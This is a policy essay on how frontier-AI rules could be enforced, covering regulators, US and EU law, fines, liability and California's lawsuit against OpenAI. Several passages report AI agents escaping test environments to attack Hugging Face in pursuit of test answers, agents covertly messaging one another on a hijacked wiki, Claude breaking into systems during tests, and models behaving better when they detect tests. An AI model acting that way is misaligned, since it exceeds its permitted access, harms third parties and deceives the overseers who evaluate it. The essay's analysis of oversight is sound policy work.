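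Hiring specialists for the agency would cost very little by the industry's standards. A 0.01% levy on the value of Anthropic's deals would raise about $52 million, enough to employ roughly 170 specialists at $300,000 each. Governments rarely pay that much, so a legislature would probably have to exempt the agency from normal civil service pay. Even then, the agency would struggle to match the shares that laboratories give their staff, and would have to recruit partly on the appeal of the work.

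Levies are common in other regulated industries. Fees from nuclear operators cover most of the US nuclear regulator's budget, and drug companies' fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines. The FDA renegotiates its fees with the industry every five years, which gives companies some influence over its budget. Fixing an AI levy by statute would be safer. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but the fee would cover only the cost of running the register of developers, so the inspectors would still depend on Congress's annual budget.

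### Capture and secrecy

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It usually happens without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, talk to their staff every week and may hope to work for them one day. After a while, the companies' view of what is reasonable sounds like common sense to the officials. A regulator can also hand over its work to companies because it is short of staff. The US aviation authority let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

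In AI, companies also help write the rules. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). After the midterm elections, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would push for strong state and federal rules. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). He is right to be suspicious, but a rule isn't bad just because a company proposed it. Legislators should worry more if no one outside the industry has the expertise to propose an alternative.

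Rosenbacke and colleagues list several remedies, including fixed terms, declared interests, technical advice from outside the laboratories, and a waiting period before a supervisor can work for a laboratory. Few people can do this work, and many of them would hesitate to take a government job if the waiting period shut them out of the best-paid employers afterwards. An agency could pay them during the wait, which is expensive but better than losing them or having them go easy on future employers. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly report to Congress, written by Congress's own auditors, on whether the private verifiers are still independent.

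Secrecy makes capture harder to notice, but a supervisor has to keep some things confidential, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards against weapons work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing that a decision was made, who made it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened, while the supervisor keeps the evidence confidential. Anyone withholding more would have to give a reason and a time limit. Readers could then see, for example, that a supervisor had approved 40 releases in a row and overruled its own staff on six of them.

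Legislators also keep secrets. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls this a consequential mistake. Such secrecy seems to be habitual. In September 2026 Reuters learned the terms of an unpublished Senate bill partly from a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least one lobbyist knew more about the bill than the public did.

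### Who decides in the United States?

Americans are also arguing about whether the states or the federal government should be in charge. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but Congress has not. In November 2025 President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, will need a deal between the parties.

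There is a good case for a single federal regulator. A model goes on sale in every state on the same day, and people in Ohio have no vote on California's rules for it. Specialists are also scarce, as New York's slow hiring suggests, and 50 state AI offices would mostly compete for the same few people. But the states have acted while Congress has not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that are trying different approaches. A federal law that blocked state rules and then went unenforced would be worse than no federal law.

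| Proposal | Who would oversee developers | What would happen to state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Independent verifiers, with state attorneys general enforcing federal standards | Three-year block on laws about developing AI models | Its sponsors revised it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An under secretary of commerce, licensed verifiers, and federal and state attorneys general | Block on state rules about frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Referred to committee; expires in January unless Congress passes it |
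| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government could block releases; senators disagreed about who would run the tests | Would override state AI laws | No text published when Reuters reported it |
| Democratic senators' plans, November 2026 | Independent evaluators, plus a new congressional committee | Unsettled | Letters, not bills |

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft. The draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model, including a Californian law that makes developers summarise their training data, but not laws about how people use AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that a national standard "should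 protect at least as much as it preempts".

That is a sensible test, and the FRONTIER Act comes closer to passing it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, the bill would displace state rules only on subjects it covers. It would preserve generally applicable laws, so California could probably still sue OpenAI for public nuisance. In comments published by Capitol Releases, the policy director of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The June draft had whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. California's own whistleblower protections might survive, since they fall outside the subjects the bill reserves.

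The FRONTIER Act would also give the federal government the power to stop a model. If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. Renewing the 90-day order would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

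This is close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues want, except that the power to order a stop would belong to a member of the president's cabinet, whom the president can dismiss. The power is also meant for emergencies. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, and a developer would not need permission to begin a risky training run.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a less obvious flaw is that the under secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. The under secretary may need to lower it because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

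The Senate draft would go further. It would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the draft. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Klobuchar, a Democrat, wanted developers to test their models with government experts. How much power the government would hold was still under discussion.

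None of this had become law when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, Thune will no longer be majority leader or Cruz chair of the Commerce Committee.

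The new majority has so far produced plans but no bills. On 19 November Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter in which he asked the candidates for majority leader to support third-party evaluation and to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement and a Senate select committee on AI. He did not mention preemption. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the job, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee gave Congress expertise, but critics came to see it as a champion of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee can also question companies and draft laws, but it cannot inspect a model.

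Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill, so any law creating a federal regulator will probably preempt some state laws. Democrats could insist that each state's rules stay in force until the federal regulator has licensed its first auditors and hired enough inspectors to do the same work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have 180 days to write its rules for auditors and would then have to license one, after which the largest developers would have up to another year to hire it. If the state laws were preempted on the day the president signed the bill, those companies could go more than 18 months without being checked by either the states or a federal auditor.

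## How would a breach be found, and what would it cost?

Even an agency with good inspectors and strong powers can fail to find out that a company has broken the rules, and sometimes the company doesn't know either. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it realised it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

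This case had a lucky start for enforcement because the victim was a technology company that could work out what had happened, and OpenAI then admitted it. A small hospital might have noticed only that its computers were slow.

### Where the evidence comes from

Company reports, such as the EU's Model Reports and the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, are the cheapest source of evidence because the company does the work. An official who relies on them alone will miss whatever the company left out or got wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complained that the EU's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computation a company has used.

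A company's report can also be too vague for anyone to prove a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Only California's attorney general can ask a court to settle such a dispute.

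Incident notices should be more specific. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must describe the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. It must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But the first deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that watches its agents less closely will have less to report.

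Some incidents also don't clearly fit any category. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the Code. OpenAI filed a report with the EU, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another incident, in May, when its models got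 out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In the United States, Fortune (2026) found no law that would have required OpenAI to disclose such events.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a report leaves out, such as a warning that managers ignored. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, as 高 describes. It also has a complaint form for the public and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may be the first to notice errors in the model's documentation. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. These protections would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco, who would have to rely on American laws such as SB 53.

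Employees can report only breaches that someone has noticed, and those who do may risk losing shares worth millions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. An AI regulator could do the same, but the penalties would have to be large, because 30% of $1 million would not make up for losing those shares.

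Document requests let an official see records that a company did not choose to publish. But they only work if the company kept the records and the official knows what to ask for, and even then the company may answer narrowly. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

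Inspectors can also test the model. Some models detect tests and behave better during them, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Inspectors also have to test the right version. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments on its models. If so, a test of the version on sale would not have shown what the experimental version might do, nor would it have shown that the test environment had holes in it or that nobody was watching the agents.

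Using several sources makes a breach more likely to be found, but the gain is smaller when the sources can fail for the same reason. Suppose that reports, notices, whistleblowers, documents and tests each have a 20% chance of revealing a breach. If the chances were independent, at least one source would reveal it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But the first four all depend on someone at the company having noticed or recorded the problem. If nobody did, only testing can reveal the breach, and the chance is 20%. A duty to monitor agents and keep the logs may therefore help enforcement more than another reporting duty.

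### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and explanations | Depends on the company's records and honesty |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary | Available when documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
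| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | To order risk reduction, an evaluation must first have raised a serious concern |
| Withdrawal (Article 93) | Restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it | Applies only to the EU market |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently |

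A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan notes. But the Commission generally can't interview staff, take statements or carry out inspections under these powers, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. This is a serious weakness, because an engineer under questioning may admit something the company's lawyers would have kept out of a written reply.

A regulation that came into force on 10 August, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers the company's right to see the Commission's file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

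The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Office asked how companies protect their models, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor them after release. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Such requests come before any formal investigation and do not imply that a company has done anything wrong.

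The Commission then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

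On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months without a formal case is not slow by EU standards. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million.

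The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it may not fit agents that got out by accident. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Legal experts disagree about this, partly because the Act is a product law and a model in testing is not yet a product.

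OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't fine it over the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened in July and the power to impose fines began in August. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it examined what the companies did about the models they were already selling, once they knew how the experimental ones had behaved. This would avoid both objections, though it would leave the testing itself unpunished.

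### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. For a company that cares only about money, breaking a rule pays when

gain > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose a company with $50 billion in turnover can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a legally required risk assessment and releasing a model three months early. The table compares the EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

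| Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty at 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | Expected penalty at the $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 million | $100,000 |
| 25% | $375 million | $250,000 |
| 50% | $750 million | $500,000 |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $1 million |

The larger fine deters the company if the chance of getting caught is above about 13% ($200 million gain ÷ $1.5 billion fine). If fines are capped at $1 million, about ten minutes of the company's revenue, it profits from skipping the assessment even if it is certain to get caught. A court could find several violations, but it would have to find 200 for the fines to match the gain.

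The comparison makes EU fines look slightly stronger than they are, because 3% is the maximum and regulators rarely impose it. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, one of the largest under that law, was only about 1%. If the hypothetical company expected a fine of 1%, or $500 million, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 40% for the fine to deter a breach.

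A bigger problem is that the gain may be much larger than $200 million. If the company's managers believe that a three-month lead will win them a market worth $20 billion, neither penalty will deter them, even if they are certain to be caught. Companies racing each other could easily believe this. They would then treat the fine as another development cost, much smaller than their computing bill.

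Heavy fines can also make breaches harder to find. Suppose a company facing a $1.5 billion fine discovers its own breach and thinks there is a 25% chance that the regulator will find it. Hiding the breach has an expected cost of $375 million, so the company will report it only if the penalty for doing so is lower. The law should therefore offer a discount of more than 75% to companies that report promptly, and ideally punish concealment separately. Similarly, American pilots who report an unintentional breach within ten days usually escape a penalty, which gives the authorities information they would otherwise not get.

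Companies do not always calculate like this. Many obey the law out of habit or fear of embarrassment. In others, a manager who will get a bonus for the launch has little reason to worry about the fine, because they expect to have left the company before it is imposed.

### Why not wait for the harm?

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a precaution even if nobody gets hurt. Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred, and makes whoever caused it pay. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches. Liability works well in principle, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

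Shavell gave two reasons why liability is often a better choice than regulation. Companies usually know more than officials about the risks of their own work and the cost of reducing them. Lawsuits also cost money only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike.

His reasons for preferring regulation apply when a company will not have to pay in full for the harm it causes. The harm may exceed what the company can afford. The company may also escape a lawsuit, for instance because the victims cannot prove who hurt them, or because the company no longer exists by the time the harm appears.

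Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, and could remove the risk for $2 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth its price to society. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $500 million, and it saves $1.5 billion on average by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims, but probably no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss.

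Advanced AI also gives developers new ways to escape a lawsuit. Investigators might never find out which model helped someone make a weapon, or whose agents broke into a computer. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough for a developer to say it did not want its agents to escape.

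The case for regulation is much stronger when the harm could be irreversible. Money cannot compensate people who have died, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to award it. Liability also depends on learning from accidents, so it fails if the first serious one leaves nobody able to learn from it. The expense of checking a dozen careful developers seems small compared with the harm one careless developer could do.

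Shavell's point about knowledge still counts against regulators, since AI companies know their models far better than officials do. But this is a reason to use both regulation and liability, as he recommended, rather than rely on lawsuits alone. Regulators can require the precautions they are sure about, and liability can give companies a reason to take the others. Liability alone would be a reasonable way to deal with the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim knew who had done it and the damage was limited.

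### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation in September. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. None of the allegations has yet been proved in court.

Part of the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court accepts this, a safety promise can become enforceable without any law specific to AI. Companies must not mislead people with such promises but are free not to make them, so this law, like SB 53,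 gives them a reason to promise less.

California also alleges a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that governments, businesses and internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In California, three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after losing a nuisance case over lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI could also argue that it has repaired its test environment, so no nuisance remains. California responds that the break-in was not an isolated event, alleging similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

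The most important allegation for enforcement is that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. According to the complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI acknowledged the higher figure to investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI did not necessarily have a duty to publish them. But the total includes only the incidents that OpenAI noticed, and it took a state investigation to reveal even that.

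California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $3.5 million. The total could be far larger if it counted each misleading message to a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

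OpenAI had already acknowledged the break-in in a report on 26 August. It said the July incident had not affected customer data, its products' functions or the availability of its services, and that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. These changes are a fair response to the demand for better safeguards, if they work, but the report does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about the old safeguards.

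Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to spend its own resources to counter the practice. A campaign group might therefore be able to ask a court to halt the development of advanced models. A judge would then have to decide whether an entire industry should stop, under a statute that does not define a dangerous model. Judges would probably be reluctant to do that while legislators are debating the same question.

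### What each penalty can prevent

Money is only one of the penalties available, and some breaches need a different one.

| Penalty | What it can prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Breaches that a company commits to save or make money | The gain exceeds the expected fine |
| Injunction | Continuation of a particular dangerous practice, including during testing | Nobody has told the court about the practice |
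| Withdrawal from the market | Further harm through a model on sale | The model is still in testing, or people have downloaded it |
| Personal liability | Recklessness by managers who expect the company to pay | The company or its insurer pays anyway |
| Prison | Deliberate breaches by people whom money does not deter | The breach was an honest mistake |

An injunction would suit the case of the company with several hundred unattended agents. A judge could order it to keep its agents off other people's networks until someone was monitoring them day and night, and could punish it for contempt if it disobeyed. The order would have to be quite specific, because lawyers would argue over what an instruction like "Test your models safely" required.

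Withdrawing a model from the market can cost a company more than any fine. If the company with $50 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in Europe, six months off the European market would cost it about $5 billion in revenue. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. He suggested that regulators might instead block a company's models from using the internet until it had fixed the problem. This would harm customers less than a recall and do more to reduce the danger.

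After the break-in at Hugging Face, American legislators proposed the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow down dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Unlike a fine, such an order could stop an attack in progress. But someone would have to notice the attack in time, and OpenAI found out about July's attack only after it was over.

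Personal liability gives managers a reason to comply even if they expect to leave before the company is fined. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, names Sam Altman as a defendant and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land (2026) reported. American law has long held executives responsible for some failures they did not personally cause. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into one of its warehouses. He was fined $250. An AI law could make a named executive responsible for each safety report by requiring them to sign it, as American law has required of company accounts since 2002, and making them liable for signing something they knew to be false.

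Prison is the one penalty that a company cannot take on for an employee. It might deter someone who expects to make billions from a breach. But prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult when experts disagree about what counts as a safe test. Engineers who fear prison might also stop writing down their worries, and investigators would lose some of their best evidence. The 20-year sentences in Sanders and Casar's bill would have this effect if people could not tell which models were illegal. Prison is better suited to lying to a regulator, destroying logs or defying an order to stop, because engineers know when they are doing these things.

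## Can the rules keep up with the technology?

All of these penalties depend on rules written earlier, often for older models. The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Companies release new AI models every few months, while a major statute usually takes years to enact.

Faster legislation would not solve the whole problem because of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's harms become clear only when it is no longer easy to change. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Some doctors objected at once, but strong evidence that everyday exposure harmed children came only in the 1970s. By then refineries and car engines relied on lead, and the United States took more than 20 years to remove it from fuel for cars. Collingridge concluded that forecasting would rarely help much and that societies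 should prefer technologies they can still correct after discovering a mistake.

With AI, regulators can face both halves of the dilemma almost at once. Businesses build a new model into their products within weeks, before anyone has studied it properly, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The next model brings new unknowns.

### How far behind is the law?

The European Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models began 1,929 days later, on 2 August 2026. The best-known measure of how much AI changed in that time is the *time horizon*, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human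 needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019. At that rate, it doubles nearly ten times in the AI Act's 1,929 days, making the tasks about 900 times longer.

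| Stage of the AI Act | Days | Doublings, at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Draft to political agreement (December 2023) | 962 | 4.9 |
| Agreement to entry into force (August 2024) | 236 | 1.2 |
| Entry into force to first duties on general-purpose models (August 2025) | 366 | 1.9 |
| First duties to powers to enforce them (August 2026) | 365 | 1.9 |

This probably understates the change, because the doubling time has been about 131 days since 2023. Using 196 days up to the end of 2022 and 131 days after that gives 13 doublings, or a 9,000-fold increase, if the trend held until August. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so one could instead count from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which still gives ten doublings at the faster rate.

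The last two rows of the table show waiting periods that legislators chose to give companies and officials time to prepare. Legislators could have saved up to two years by cutting these periods, without drafting or negotiating any faster.

The measure has serious limits. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them, unlike the work in most jobs. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the test contains too few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times for the longest tasks are mostly guesses, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

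The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doublings are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

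A more basic criticism is that the test exaggerates what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, so real work would lag the test by less than two years. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean real progress is slower than the test suggests.

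Time horizons are good enough for a rough comparison with the pace of legislation, although they do not measure danger and no law should treat them as if they did. Even if the true doubling time were twice the estimated 196 days, the tasks AI could complete would still have become about 30 times longer while the EU wrote its law and prepared to enforce it.

### The 2026 postponements

In July 2026 the EU lengthened part of the gap. The Commission had proposed a set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They came into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), six days before the main duties on high-risk systems were due to begin.

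| Duties | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay was that companies needed standards and other guidance that did not exist yet (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*; Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). National governments were late too. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement. So the delay came mostly from slow preparation by public bodies and standards committees, and had little to do with sudden advances in the technology.

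It would be unfair to fine a company for missing a standard that nobody has written. But people wrongly rejected by hiring software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and companies may conclude that deadlines in AI law are negotiable. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and it added bans, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The EU made these changes in about eight months, so it can amend the Act fairly quickly when governments agree.

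### Updating a law without passing a new one

Legislators can avoid some of these delays by giving officials a *delegated power* to change specified details of a statute. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can amend the compute threshold for systemic risk as algorithms and hardware improve. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

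Delegation weakens democratic control because few voters will notice a technical amendment. Courts therefore limit how much can be delegated. The EU's treaties allow the Commission to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, so it could adjust a threshold but not create a licensing regime.

American courts have become more suspicious of agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading as they had before. If Congress told an agency to "keep AI safe" and the agency ordered a halt to large training runs, the agency would probably lose in court. However, the Court accepted in *Loper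 Bright* that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion. A bill could state that the regulator may lower the compute threshold as far as 10^24 operations if it publishes its evidence. The drafters would have to guess which powers the regulator will need, which is a smaller version of Collingridge's dilemma.

A *review clause* requires someone to reconsider a law by a fixed date. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses, but the first full evaluation of the Act isn't due until 2029, with another every four years after that. Four years is enough time for about seven doublings, even at the slower rate.

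A *sunset clause* goes further, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. This removes obsolete rules, but it also helps those who want no rule at all. In 2004 a US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. For AI, it would be safer to keep the duty permanent and let only the technical details expire. A test's pass mark could expire every two years and be replaced by a stricter default unless officials set a new one. Companies would then want the review to happen on time.

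Governments can also put the details in a code that they revise often, as Britain does with its Highway Code. Failing to follow the code's advice is usually not an offence in itself, but a court can take the failure into account. Ministers can revise the code unless Parliament objects within 40 days. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar role for frontier models, and its first version took nine months to draft.

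Frequent revision makes it harder for a company to know what the law will require when its next model is ready. Officials could publish changes on fixed dates and let companies follow the previous version for a few months. The rules would still lag behind the technology during that time, but a three-month lag is much better than a five-year one.

### Duties triggered by tests

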